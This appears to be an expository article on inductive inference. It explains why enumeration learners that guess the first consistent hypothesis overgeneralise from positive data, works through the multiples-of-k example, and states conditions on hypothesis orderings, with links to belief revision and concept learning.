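# Overgeneralisation by enumeration learners: how taking the first consistent hypothesis can fix on too broad a concept

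## Learning a concept from positive examples only

An enumeration learner infers a set from examples by going through a fixed list of candidate sets in order and guessing the first one that fits every example so far. Learning theorists have studied this procedure since the 1960s, at first as part of a mathematical account of how anyone could learn a language from its sentences. If the learner sees only members of the set, a candidate that is too broad will fit every example. When such a candidate comes before the correct one in the list, the learner settles on it and never corrects the overgeneralisation.

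Shafer's (2021) Berkeley lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, introduce the problem with a guessing game. A teacher has a set of natural numbers in mind and reveals its members one at a time, and the learner guesses the whole set after each one. The teacher reveals 6, and the learner guesses the set containing only 6. After 18, the learner changes its guess to the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. The next number, 14, is not a multiple of 6, so the learner changes its guess to the multiples of 2 and keeps it after 1002.

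The teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is right, and the five numbers are consistent with several guesses. They are all even, but they are also all natural numbers, and they might be the set's only members. Shafer compares the learner to a scientist, who can find that an observation contradicts a theory but can never prove that the theory is true. At best, either one arrives at a good hypothesis and later finds nothing that forces a change.

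### Gold's model

The game is an informal version of a model that E. Mark Gold set out in a 1964 memorandum and then in a 1967 paper, "Language identification in the limit". *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the field, quotes Gold's aim as "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'", which could be used to study in theory how to achieve the ability artificially. People cannot fully state the rules of the language they speak, so a learner, human or machine, has to learn the language from samples of it.

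Gold considered learners who see sentences marked as correct or incorrect, and learners who see only correct ones. Researchers took the second, harder case seriously because children seem to learn language that way. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, reviewed evidence that adults do not usually correct a child's ungrammatical sentences, and that children take little notice when they do. Brown and Hanlon (1970) looked for subtler signals in how parents responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found no difference. Shafer's example is that a child will probably hear *don't tickle me*, but is much less likely to hear *don't giggle me* with some sign that it is wrong. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, still give the same reason for studying learning from correct sentences alone.

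Gold's model is only a rough description of how children learn language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, objects that the model has no time limit for learning, whereas children acquire their language within a few years (after about 4.3 million sentences, by Morgan's 1989 estimate). The model also requires the learner to succeed on every possible order of presentation, including bizarre ones that no child meets. These objections limit what one can conclude about children, but they don't affect the mathematics, which applies to sets of any kind.

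A *concept* is a set of items, such as all multiples of 6. The items can be numbers or strings of symbols; Gold's were strings, which is why concepts are called "languages" in much of the literature. The *target* is the concept the learner has to find, and the *class* is the set of possible targets. The class can be written as a finite or infinite list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Given any item and any position in the list, the learner can check whether the item belongs to the concept at that position. A *hypothesis* is a concept that the learner may guess.

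Learnability is a property of classes of concepts. Johnson points out that any single concept is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses that concept, regardless of the data. The difficulty is finding one learner that reaches the correct hypothesis for every target in the class.

*Positive data* are an endless sequence of examples in which every example belongs to the target and every member of the target appears at least once. Gold called such a sequence a text. The examples can come in any order and can repeat, so a teacher may show 6 a thousand times before showing 14. If members could be left out, a teacher whose target was the even numbers could show only multiples of 6 for ever, and no learner could tell which of the two sets was the target. *Labelled data*, which Gold called an informant, are a sequence that includes every item, each labelled as a member or non-member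 of the target. A hypothesis is *consistent* with the data so far if it contains every positive example and no negative one. Positive data include no negative examples, so a hypothesis is consistent with them if it contains every example shown so far.

A learner *identifies the target in the limit* if, on every sequence of positive data for that target, its guesses are right from some step onwards. It identifies a class if it does this for every target in it. The learner may make any finite number of wrong guesses first, and it need not know when it has made the last one. Pinker remarks that by this definition the learner can never know when, or even whether, it has succeeded.

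Identification in the limit does not require the right answer after a fixed number of examples, because even a class of two concepts can make that impossible. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. Whatever number of examples is fixed in advance, the teacher can begin with that many strings of even length. Both concepts are then still possible, and a learner who names either one is wrong if the target is the other. The learner can still easily identify the target in the limit by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears, if one ever does, and "all strings" from then on.

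### The first consistent hypothesis

Gold used a general method for proving that a learner can identify a class, which Johnson describes under the name "identification by enumeration". Let S be the set of examples seen up to the present step. On positive data the enumeration learner guesses

L_i, for the least i such that S ⊆ L_i.

The enumeration learner guesses the first concept in the list that contains all the data so far. With labelled data, the concept must also exclude every negative example, and the learner then succeeds on every class of concepts that can be listed. This result is Gold's, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates it with its proof.

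Shafer's numbers illustrate the rule if the list is the multiples of 6, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 2, and all natural numbers, in that order. The learner stays on the multiples of 6 after seeing 6, 18 and 60. The example 14 rules out both the multiples of 6 and the multiples of 3, so the learner moves to the multiples of 2. It stays there after seeing 1002, which is also a multiple of 2.

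Much of the method's appeal is that the target must be somewhere in the list. Suppose it first appears at position z. The target contains every example, so the search for a consistent hypothesis always ends at z or earlier. Once an example contradicts a hypothesis, that hypothesis stays ruled out because the example remains in the data. The learner therefore only moves down the list and changes its guess at most z − 1 times. If it reaches L_z, it stays there, since no later example can contradict the target. Pinker draws the procedure as a flowchart with no "stop" box. The learner succeeds if it enters the loop in which its current guess survives each new example, has the right guess when it does, and never leaves.

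Learning by enumeration is extremely slow. Pinker works out the case of finite-state grammars, a simple kind of rule system, with seven words and seven auxiliary symbols. A learner would have to test more than a googol of them (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) before going on to anything more complex. Yet no other learner is faster on every target. Pinker takes the argument for this from Gold. Suppose that at some step a rival already names the target while the enumeration learner names a different concept, L_i. Since L_i is consistent with the examples so far, the same examples could have come first if L_i had been the target. In that case the enumeration learner would have been right at that step and the rival wrong. A rival that is faster on one target is therefore slower on another.

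This argument also holds for positive data, but it shows only that no other learner beats the enumeration learner on all targets at once. The enumeration learner may still never reach L_z.

### What a positive example can refute

The learner reaches L_z only if the data contradict every hypothesis before it in the enumeration. A positive example contradicts a hypothesis only by lying outside it, and every positive example comes from the target. Because every member of the target eventually appears, the data will refute any hypothesis that lacks at least one member, but they will never refute a hypothesis that contains the whole target.

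Suppose the target is the set of even numbers. The multiples of 6 are too small a set, and the example 14 refutes them. The multiples of 3 wrongly include 9, but they also leave out 14, so the same example refutes them. The set of all natural numbers is wrong too, since it includes 7, but it fits every even number the teacher reveals. Only a negative example, such as 7 labelled "not a member", could expose the mistake, and positive data contain none. A hypothesis is *overgeneral* if, like this one, it properly contains the target (that is, contains all of it and something more). Pinker quotes Gold as saying that once a learner's guess is too broad, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong".

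Kleinberg and Mullainathan's pair of concepts is enough to make the enumeration learner fail. Suppose "all strings" is first in the list and "strings of even length" is second. If the target is the set of all strings, the learner's first guess is correct. If the target is the set of even-length strings, the first guess is too broad, but every example is consistent with it, so the learner never reaches the second concept. The learner would keep its guess even after a million even-length strings in a row, which would make most people suspicious, because it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. The same failure occurs with the multiples of k when a broader set of multiples comes before the target in the list.

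The pattern also appears outside mathematics, in accounts of how children learn words and grammar. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) describes a child who thinks *dog* means any animal. Every time someone calls a dog a dog, that is consistent with the child's idea. In Johnson's example from syntax, a child might arrive at a language that has every English sentence and also sentences with the verb in front, such as *Kicked Mary the boy*. Hearing correct English would never show the child that the extra sentences are wrong.

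Some apparent cases of overgeneralisation in children are not overgeneral in the strict sense. Shafer lists *goed* among the forms that children produce by extending a rule too far. If a child's grammar allows *goed* but not *went*, it lacks a form that English contains, and the first *went* the child hears contradicts it. If the grammar allows both forms, hearing *went* does not contradict it, and *goed* remains. Shafer notes that children eventually stop making such errors with little correction. A child who once allowed both forms has then presumably dropped *goed* for some reason other than a contradiction.

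A learner can be built to do the same. For example, it could start by guessing "all strings", switch to "even length" if the first hundred examples all have even length, and return permanently to "all strings" if an odd-length string appears. When the target is the set of even-length strings, this learner's guess is too broad for the first ninety-nine examples and correct from then on. It identifies both concepts in the limit, because the definition allows any finite number of errors. The enumeration learner cannot make that switch, because no positive example can contradict a guess that properly contains the target. Gold proved that for some classes of concepts no learner can succeed from positive data alone, but this pair is not one of them. The enumeration learner fails here because of the combination of its rule and the order of its list.

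## The multiples of k: how the learner gets stuck

The enumeration learner identifies all four concepts in the list that suited the numbers in Shafer's guessing game: the multiples of 6, of 3, of 2, and all natural numbers, in that order. The list works because broader concepts come after narrower ones, so the learner reaches "all natural numbers" only when the data have ruled out the other three. But if the class contains the multiples of k for every positive whole number k, the learner fails on all but finitely many targets, whatever order its list is in.

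For each positive whole number k, let

L_k = {k, 2k, 3k, 4k, …}.

L₁ is the set of all positive whole numbers, L₂ is the set of even ones, and L₆ is 6, 12, 18 and so on. The subscript now gives the number whose multiples make up the concept, rather than the concept's position in the learner's list, which can be in any order.

### Divisors and overgeneral hypotheses

L_a is a subset of L_b exactly when b divides a. If L_a is a subset of L_b, then a belongs to L_b because it belongs to L_a, so b divides a. Conversely, if b divides a, then every multiple of a is a multiple of b, so L_a is a subset of L_b.

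Replacing k with a smaller divisor of k therefore makes the concept broader. The multiples of 12 lie inside the multiples of 6, which lie inside the multiples of 3. Since 1 divides every number, L₁ contains every other concept in the class. Some concepts overlap without either containing the other. For example, L₄ and L₆ share the multiples of 12, but L₆ lacks 4 and L₄ lacks 6.

For a target L_k, the overgeneral hypotheses are every L_d where d is a divisor of k other than k itself. The target L₁₂ has five: L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ and L₆. Because 7 is prime, L₇ has only L₁, and L₁ has none.

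A hypothesis L_d is consistent with the examples so far exactly when d divides all of them, and the learner guesses the first consistent hypothesis in its list. A new example can rule out hypotheses but can't add any. If the target is L_k, then once the teacher shows k itself, the consistent hypotheses are exactly those L_d for which d divides k. This set never changes afterwards, because every later example is a multiple of k.

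### Two lists

Suppose the list is in the natural order, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and the target is L₆. The teacher shows 12, 18, 30 and 6.

| Example | Hypotheses still consistent | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₆, L₁₂ | L₁ |
| 18 | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₆ | L₁ |
| 30 | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₆ | L₁ |
| 6 | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₆ | L₁ |

The first two examples reduce an infinite class to four possibilities, including the correct one. But this doesn't affect the learner's guess, because L₁ is first in the list and fits every example. Every later example will be a multiple of 6, and therefore a multiple of 1, so the learner will keep answering "the multiples of 1" forever.

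In the natural order, the learner answers L₁ whatever the target is and whatever data it sees, so it is right only when the target is L₁.

The learner does somewhat better with a different list. Suppose the order is 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, then 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on. The table shows the learner's guesses for four targets, with three examples each.

| Target | Examples | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| L₄ | 12, 8, 4 | L₆, L₄, L₄ |
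| L₁₂ | 12, 24, 36 | L₆, L₆, L₆ |
| L₁₀ | 30, 10, 20 | L₆, L₂, L₂ |
| L₅ | 60, 20, 15 | L₆, L₄, L₁ |

When the target is L₄, the learner first guesses L₆. The second example, 8, is not in L₆, so the learner moves on to L₄ and stays there. When the target is L₁₂, the learner also guesses L₆ first, but here the guess is overgeneral. Every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6, so no example contradicts L₆ and the learner never leaves it.

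When the target is L₁₀, the earlier example 30 has already ruled out L₄, and the example 10 rules out L₆ and L₃. The learner then moves to L₂ and keeps it. L₅ would also have been overgeneral, but less so, since a fifth of all numbers are multiples of 5 and half are multiples of 2. The learner can never guess L₅, because it comes after L₁, which is always consistent.

This is also why the learner fails to identify the target L₅. The data rule out L₆ and then L₄, and the learner settles on L₁. Four fifths of the numbers in L₁ are not in L₅.

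With this list, the learner identifies five targets: L₆, L₄, L₃, L₂ and L₁. For every other target, it ends at one of these five. It ends at L₆ if k is a multiple of 6, at L₄ for other multiples of 4, at L₃ for other multiples of 3, at L₂ for other even numbers, and at L₁ for everything else. Grouping the values of k by their remainder on division by 12 shows that the learner ends at each of L₆, L₄, L₃ and L₂ for a sixth of them, and at L₁ for a third.

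### Where the learner ends up

In all of these runs, as for any class and any list, the learner converges to the first concept in the list that contains the target.

To see why, call that concept M. It exists because the target is in the list and contains itself. Positive data never contradict M. Each concept before M lacks some member of the target, so the data eventually contradict it. Only finitely many concepts come before M, so after some step the data have contradicted them all. From then on M is the first consistent hypothesis, and the learner guesses it forever.

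The learner therefore identifies a target exactly when no concept earlier in the list properly contains it. Some classes can be ordered so that this holds for every target, but others, including the multiples, cannot.

The order in which the teacher shows the examples can affect how long the learner takes, but not which hypothesis it settles on. If the target is L₁₂ in the second list, showing 12 first leaves only six consistent hypotheses, but the learner still settles on L₆. If the target is L₄, a teacher could start with a million multiples of 12. The learner would guess L₆ throughout, and would move to L₄ only when a multiple of 4 that is not a multiple of 6 appeared.

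### Why no ordering is good enough

The natural order is an especially bad choice because it puts L₁ first. Moving L₁ further down the list lets the learner identify more targets, but L₁ always has some finite position p, which limits how many targets the learner can identify.

If a target is not among the first p concepts in the list, L₁ contains it and comes before it. By the rule above, the learner then converges to L₁ or to an even earlier concept that contains the target, not to the target itself. The learner can therefore identify at most p targets. Since the class is infinite, the learner fails on all but finitely many of its members under every ordering.

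If L₁ is in the millionth position, for example, the learner identifies at most a million targets. That is at most one in a thousand of the first billion concepts, L₁ to L₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, and the proportion falls towards zero as more concepts are included. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow a list to contain the same concept more than once, but repetitions can't help here because the learner never gets past the first appearance of L₁.

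The bound of p targets is the best possible. For any number N, the list can begin N, N − 1, N − 2 and so on down to 1, with all larger numbers after that. L₁ is then in position N, and the learner identifies every target from L₁ to L_N, because a number's proper divisors are smaller than it and so come later in this part of the list. If only finitely many targets mattered and they were known in advance, a single list could handle them all. The learner fails because its list must be fixed for the whole infinite class before the target is known.

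L₁ cannot come after all the other concepts, because there are infinitely many of them and every position in a list of this kind has only finitely many others before it. Reversing the sequence (…, 4, 3, 2, 1) does put every concept before the broader ones that contain it, but the reversed sequence has no beginning, so a learner looking for the first consistent hypothesis would have nowhere to start.

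### Changing the class

The proof uses L₁, so suppose we remove it and leave only L₂, L₃, L₄ and so on. The only remaining concept that contains L₇ is L₇ itself, and the same is true for every prime. The learner now identifies every prime target, whatever order it tries the concepts in. It therefore succeeds on infinitely many targets, whereas before it succeeded on only finitely many.

The learner still fails to identify most targets. In the natural order, it ends at the smallest prime factor of k, because that is the smallest divisor of k greater than 1. It guesses L₃ when the target is L₁₅, and L₇ when the target is L₉₁. It therefore identifies the target exactly when k is prime, which is the case for 78,498 of the 999,999 targets from L₂ to L₁₀₀₀₀₀₀.

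Changing the order can let the learner identify Lₖ for some composite k. If L₄ comes before L₂, L₉ before L₃, L₂₅ before L₅ and so on, the learner also identifies Lₖ whenever k is the square of a prime. But L₂ still has a finite position in the list, so only finitely many languages come before it, as with L₁. The learner therefore fails on Lₖ for all but finitely many even k. The same is true for the multiples of 3, of 5, and of every other prime.

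Even without L₁ and with the best possible ordering, the learner identifies almost none of the class. With finitely many exceptions, the targets it identifies are neither even nor multiples of 3, which leaves at most a third of all numbers. Excluding multiples of 5 as well leaves four fifteenths, and excluding the multiples of more and more primes brings the proportion down towards zero.

Removing more of the broad concepts doesn't solve the problem either. Restricting k to powers of 2 gives the concepts L₁, L₂, L₄, L₈ and so on, each containing all the later ones. If L₁ is removed, L₂ becomes the broadest concept and makes the learner fail on all but finitely many targets. If L₂ is removed too, L₄ has the same effect. After any finite number of removals, there is still a broadest concept with infinitely many others inside it.

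Removing all the composites does work, whatever order the concepts are listed in. The class then consists of L₂, L₃, L₅, L₇ and so on, and none of these contains another. Any concept listed before the target therefore lacks some member of the target, and the learner rejects that concept when the missing member eventually appears in the data.

Enumeration works for the same reason when the learner has to find a function, as in the textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration*. As Shafer notes, a function can be written as a set of pairs, each an input x and its output. Suppose the target function doubles a number and an earlier hypothesis squares it. Both give 4 for the input 2, so the pair (2, 4) doesn't distinguish them, but (3, 6) does, because squaring 3 gives 9. Two different functions on the same inputs must give different outputs for at least one input, and a positive example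 of one function at that input contradicts the other. Neither set of pairs can properly contain the other, so no hypothesis is overgeneral.

The other way to make the class manageable is to keep only the values of k up to some limit N. The learner then identifies every target if the list is in descending order, from L_N to L₁. With N = 100 and the examples 12, 18, 30 and 6, the learner first guesses L₁₂, then changes to L₆ when it sees 18, and stays there. Its first guess was too narrow, a mistake that a positive example can correct. If the same finite class is listed in ascending order, the learner answers L₁ every time, as before.

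If the learner tries values of k in descending order from N, the first consistent value is the largest common divisor of the examples that does not exceed N. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) identify the whole infinite class by calculating the greatest common divisor of the examples, which requires no list of hypotheses and no limit on k.

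If the target lies beyond the limit, the learner ends at too broad a concept. Suppose N is 1,000. If the target is L₁₀₀₂, the learner ends at L₅₀₁, and half of the numbers in its guess are correct. For L₁₀₀₃ it ends at L₅₉, because 1,003 is 17 × 59, and only one number in seventeen is correct. For L₁₀₀₉ it ends at L₁, because 1,009 is prime. All three targets are just above the limit, and how badly the learner does depends entirely on how each number factorises. Raising the limit to 1,009 would bring all three into the class, but other targets would still lie just above the new limit.

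### The general case

Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain why direct enumeration fails for lists of concepts in general. They study a different task, in which the learner has to produce new members of the target but need not name it. An obvious strategy is to enumerate as before and produce items from the current guess. If the learner ever reaches the target, everything it produces from then on will be correct.

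As with the multiples, though, the learner may settle permanently on an earlier concept that properly contains the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the items it produces are then not guaranteed to belong to the target. If the target is L₆ and the learner has settled on L₁, it may produce 7, 8 and 9, none of which is a multiple of 6.

Producing these wrong numbers doesn't help the learner find its mistake, because in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model it gets no feedback on whether the items it produces are correct. It can check whether 7 belongs to any concept it names, such as L₆, but not whether 7 belongs to the target, because it isn't told which concept is the target.

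Kleinberg and Mullainathan also argue that no small correction to direct enumeration could make it identify every class. If it worked for every list of concepts, it would always identify the target from positive data, and Gold proved that no learner can do this for some classes. This argument doesn't explain why enumeration fails on the multiples, because a learner can identify them in the limit. The learner that uses the greatest common divisor does so, and a general result by Dana Angluin, included in the survey by Lange and colleagues, also shows that it is possible. A class is learnable from positive data if each item belongs to only finitely many of its concepts. The number 12 belongs to six of the sets of multiples, one for each of its divisors, and every other number also has finitely many divisors.

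For their own task, Kleinberg and Mullainathan still assume that the target has some finite position in the list, but they drop the rule of keeping a hypothesis until an example contradicts it. Their method goes on examining concepts further down the list even while the current one fits all the data.

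## Which orderings of the hypotheses work

An enumeration learner settles on the first concept in its list that contains the target. When the concepts are the sets of multiples of k, that concept is nearly always too broad, whatever the order of the list. Some other classes can be ordered so that the learner identifies every target, and one can tell which classes these are by counting the concepts inside each concept.

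### Narrower concepts first

An enumeration learner identifies every concept in a class from positive data if and only if each concept first appears in the list before all the concepts that properly contain it.

The learner identifies a target concept exactly when no concept earlier in the list properly contains it. It therefore identifies the whole class exactly when each concept in the class comes before all those that properly contain it.

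The theorem requires "strings of even length" to come before "all strings". Two concepts can come in either order when neither contains the other, as with L₄ and L₆.

### When such a list exists

The *proper subconcepts* of a concept are the other concepts of the class that lie inside it. A list that works for the whole class exists if and only if every concept has finitely many proper subconcepts.

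All the proper subconcepts of B must come before B, but a concept in position p has only p − 1 places before it. So if B has infinitely many proper subconcepts, B cannot be placed anywhere in the ordering.

For the other direction, start with any list of the class and copy it into a new one. Before copying a concept, copy any of its proper subconcepts that the new list still lacks, narrower ones before broader ones. There are finitely many of these, so each step ends and the copying eventually reaches every concept. If the class is the finite sets of numbers and the old list begins {1, 2, 3}, {5}, {2, 3, 4}, the new list begins

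{1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {5}, {4}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 3, 4}.

To check that the new list meets the condition, suppose A lies properly inside B. If the procedure copies B because it has reached B in the old list, it has already copied all of B's subconcepts, including A. If it instead copies B because B lies inside some broader concept C, then A lies inside C too, and the procedure puts A before B because A is narrower.

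This construction requires knowing which concepts lie inside which others. A learner that can only check items one at a time may be unable to find this out, because two infinite concepts can agree on every item it has checked so far. The theorem therefore guarantees that a list exists, but not that a program can produce it.

A suitable list exists only if each concept has finitely many narrower concepts in the class. Each set of multiples L_k contains infinitely many others, so this class has no suitable list, even though each L_k lies inside only finitely many others, one for each divisor of k other than k itself.

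### Testing the condition

The table applies the condition to four classes of sets of positive whole numbers.

| Class | Proper subconcepts of each concept | Order that works |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty finite sets | 2ᵐ − 2, for a set with m members | By binary code |
| Initial segments {1, …, n} | n − 1 | Increasing n |
| Sets that omit exactly one number | None | Any |
| Final segments {n, n + 1, …} | Infinitely many | None |

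The binary code of a finite set is the binary number with a 1 in the x-th place from the right for each member x, and 0 elsewhere. The set {1, 3} has the code 101, which is 5 in decimal. Removing a member changes a 1 to a 0 and lowers the code, so in a list ordered by code, every set comes after all its smaller subsets. If the teacher shows 3 and then 1, the learner guesses {3}, whose code is 4, and then {1, 3}. With this list, its guess is always exactly the set of numbers it has seen. Once every member of a finite target has appeared, the guess is right and stays right.

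With the initial segments in increasing order, the learner guesses that the target runs up to the largest number seen. Other orderings of the same class can fail. If {1, …, 100} is moved to the front, the learner can't identify any of the 99 smaller segments. If each pair of neighbours is swapped, so that the values of n run 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, it can't identify {1, …, n} for any odd n. When the target is {1, 2, 3}, for instance, the learner reaches {1, 2, 3, 4} first and stays there.

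Among the sets that omit one number, none contains another, because each includes the number the other omits. If the learner tries these sets in increasing order of the number they omit, it guesses the set that omits the smallest number it hasn't yet seen. If the target omits 7, the learner settles on the right answer once 1 to 6 have all appeared.

No ordering of the final segments works, for the same reason as with the multiples. Each segment contains all those that start later, so {1, 2, 3, …} has infinitely many proper subconcepts. Wherever it stands in the list, some of them come after it, and the learner never reaches those. A different learner can still learn the class easily by guessing the segment that starts at the smallest number seen so far, because the smallest member of the target eventually appears. After 12, 9 and 7 it guesses {7, 8, 9, …}, and if the target starts at 7, it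 never changes that guess.

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, present the same problem in terms of states of the world, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The observation Oₙ is possible in the states from s₀ up to sₙ, so in state s₃ an agent can observe O₃, O₄, O₅ and everything after, which is a final segment. Their learner names the highest-numbered state that fits all the observations, which is the same as taking the smallest number seen.

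A footnote in *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* describes enumeration as "not a very powerful strategy" for learning languages from positive data. In an exercise in the same textbook, readers are asked to prove that enumeration identifies two particular classes but fails on a third, which some other learner identifies. The hypotheses can be listed in any order, even one that no program could produce, so more computing power would not prevent the failure.

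### Orders that are not lists

Every concept in a list has only finitely many others before it, which implies the finiteness condition. Researchers in belief revision, the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, allow other kinds of order. In a method called conditioning, an agent ranks hypotheses by plausibility, discards those that an observation contradicts, and believes the most plausible of the rest. If the ranking is a list, this agent is an enumeration learner.

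One class consists of L₁ and, for each prime p, the set Lₚ of multiples of p. No list works for this class, because L₁ would have to come after infinitely many proper subconcepts. But an agent can rank the sets Lₚ in increasing order of p and place L₁ behind them all. After the example 12, only L₂, L₃ and L₁ remain, and the agent believes L₂. If 15 comes next, it moves to L₃, and if 7 follows, to L₁. With this ranking, the agent identifies every target in the class.

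For the class of all multiples, the agent can use a ranking in which a larger k is more plausible. An enumeration learner could not use this order because it has no first hypothesis. The agent has no most plausible hypothesis at first either, but a single example gives it one. Once it sees 12, only six hypotheses remain, and L₁₂ is the most plausible. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag et al. prove that whenever any learner can identify a class, some ranking lets a conditioning agent identify it. They also prove that this no longer holds if rankings with an endless sequence of ever more plausible hypotheses are excluded.

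Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, work out exactly which rankings succeed. A ranking that compares every pair of hypotheses succeeds exactly when each concept has a finite set of members such that the concept ranks ahead of every other concept containing all of them. The same rankings work if the agent moves contradicted hypotheses to the back instead of discarding them.

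For a list, this condition amounts to putting narrower concepts first. Only finitely many concepts come before a concept T. If none of them contains T, each lacks some member of T, and taking one such member for each gives the finite set that Baccini and colleagues require. For other rankings, putting narrower concepts first is not enough. Suppose we add the set of all numbers to the initial segments and rank it last. Any finite set of examples fits some initial segment, so the agent never believes "all numbers", even when that is the target. No other ranking would help, because no learner can identify this class, as Baltag and colleagues note.

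### Searching from general to specific

Many practical procedures begin with the broadest hypothesis, which is the worst starting point when the data are all positive. This order is common partly because it saves work. If a hypothesis leaves out a positive example, so does every more specific version of it, and the procedure can discard that whole branch at once.

The Model Inference System, a program from the early 1980s, works from general hypotheses to more specific ones. It infers logic programs, which are sets of rules for deriving facts, from examples of true and false facts. Shapiro modelled the underlying algorithm, described in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981), on Karl Popper's account of science as a series of conjectures and refutations. The system's first conjecture is a contradiction, from which every fact follows. When a conjecture implies a false fact,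 the system tries less general ones.

Ishizaka (1987), in *Model Inference Incorporating Generalization*, traces this strategy to Gold's enumeration and notes that it depends on negative facts, since nothing else can refute a general hypothesis. Ishizaka's program, GEMINI, starts from the positive facts instead, but it showed the same dependence in a run where it had to learn the rule for joining two lists. After two positive facts, GEMINI conjectured that joining any list that begins with *a* to any other list can give any list that begins with *a*. This conjecture covers every correct join whose first list begins with *a*, but also many incorrect ones. It was refuted by the negative fact that joining [a] to [b] does not give [a].

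Shapiro's system does receive negative facts, and with them it can identify its target in the limit. Without them, it would never leave the contradiction it started with. Martin and Osherson (2001), in *Induction by enumeration*, also find that a form of enumeration can be as powerful as any method when the data record which basic statements are true of a structure and which are false.

Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes an algorithm that searches from both the specific and the general ends of the ordering. In the chapter's main example, the learner must learn on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day, including the sky, the air temperature and the forecast. For each attribute, a hypothesis either requires a particular value or allows any value. The most general hypothesis allows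 any value for all six, so it covers every day. Mitchell calls the set of hypotheses consistent with the data the *version space*. The algorithm keeps track of this set by storing only its most specific and most general members.

The data begin with two sunny, warm days on which Aldo enjoyed the sport. The algorithm broadens its most specific hypothesis, but its most general one is still "every day". Aldo did not enjoy the sport on the third day, which was cold and rainy. This contradicts "every day", so the algorithm replaces that hypothesis with three narrower ones: sunny days, warm days, and days with a forecast of no change. On the fourth day Aldo enjoyed the sport although the forecast was for a change, so the algorithm eliminates the last of the three.

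A positive example can remove a general hypothesis only after a negative example has made that hypothesis narrower than "every day". With only positive examples, "every day" remains the most general hypothesis in the version space.

Mitchell's hypotheses describe 972 different non-empty concepts. An enumeration learner that lists "every day" first identifies only that concept from positive data. If it lists the hypotheses that fix all six attributes first, then those that fix five, and so on, it identifies all 972, because a broader concept always fixes fewer attributes than the concepts inside it. Mitchell leaves open why a learner should prefer the most specific consistent hypothesis to the most general one. The ordering theorem gives a reason for positive data, since later examples can correct a guess that is too narrow but not one that is too broad.

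### Listing the simplest hypothesis first

A list can also put broad concepts first unintentionally if it orders hypotheses by the length of their descriptions, shortest first, which is a natural choice. A narrow concept usually needs a longer description than "everything" because the description has to specify what the concept excludes.

For the multiples, the numeral k describes L_k. In decimal notation, the nine single-digit numerals come first, and L₁ is among them. The learner therefore identifies at most nine targets, and it identifies all nine if the list breaks ties in favour of larger numbers. In binary, 1 is the only single-digit numeral, so L₁ comes first and the learner identifies nothing else. Both notations are reasonable ways to measure simplicity, but with either one the learner identifies only finitely many of the infinitely many languages in the class.

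Finite automata give a more extreme case. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states according to what it reads, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. An automaton with one state therefore accepts either every string or none, and the first positive example rules out "none". A learner that tries the automata with the fewest states first will guess "all strings" from that example onwards, whatever the target. If the target is "strings of even length", the learner never tries the two-state automaton that would be correct, which has one state for even lengths and one for odd.

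No list works for all the sets that finite automata accept, because infinitely many of them lie inside "all strings" and only finitely many can come before it. Still, ordering by number of states does as badly as any order can. The first non-empty concept in any list is identifiable, since no earlier concept contains it, and in this order it is the only non-empty concept the learner can identify.

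### Short descriptions and large sets

One could reply that a learner ought to prefer simple hypotheses because simplicity is a sound guide. *Systems That Learn*, the textbook with the exercise on enumeration, discusses this preference in *Strictly Minimal Identification of Languages*. People widely regard conciseness as a virtue in a theory, and a child's brain can't hold an arbitrarily large grammar, so learners whose final hypotheses are small are worth studying.

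"Small" here means having a short description. "The multiples of 6" and "the even numbers that are also multiples of 3" describe the same concept, so choosing the shorter description doesn't change which numbers are included. Preferring shorter descriptions can cause overgeneralisation only when the shorter one describes a larger set.

Whether listing the shortest descriptions first works depends on the class. A single numeral n can describe either the initial segment {1, …, n} or the final segment {n, n + 1, …}. Suppose the learner lists shorter numerals first, and smaller numbers first among numerals of equal length. For initial segments, this order puts smaller sets first, so the learner identifies every target. For final segments, it puts larger sets first, so the learner always answers {1, 2, 3, …}.

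One version of the reply is consistent with the ordering theorem. Baltag and colleagues discuss the philosopher Kevin Kelly's defence of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. In this tradition, the order of simplicity should follow the structure of the possible observations. On positive data, an observation can show that "even numbers" is too narrow, but none can show that "all numbers" is too broad. An order that follows the observations must therefore put "even numbers" first, although its description is longer. Baltag and colleagues regard their results as support for Ockham's razor if one interprets the agent's plausibility ranking as a ranking by simplicity. This defends rankings that suit the evidence, but it doesn't support ranking by length of description.

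One argument for listing short descriptions first is that the targets people care about tend to have them. If L₁, the set of all numbers, is the target more often than L₆, then L₁ is a sensible guess before any data arrive, but much less sensible after a thousand examples that are all multiples of 6. An enumeration learner still guesses L₁, because it ranks the hypotheses before seeing any data and does not penalise L₁ for how poorly it accounts for the examples.

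## Concepts that can be learned, but not by taking the first consistent hypothesis

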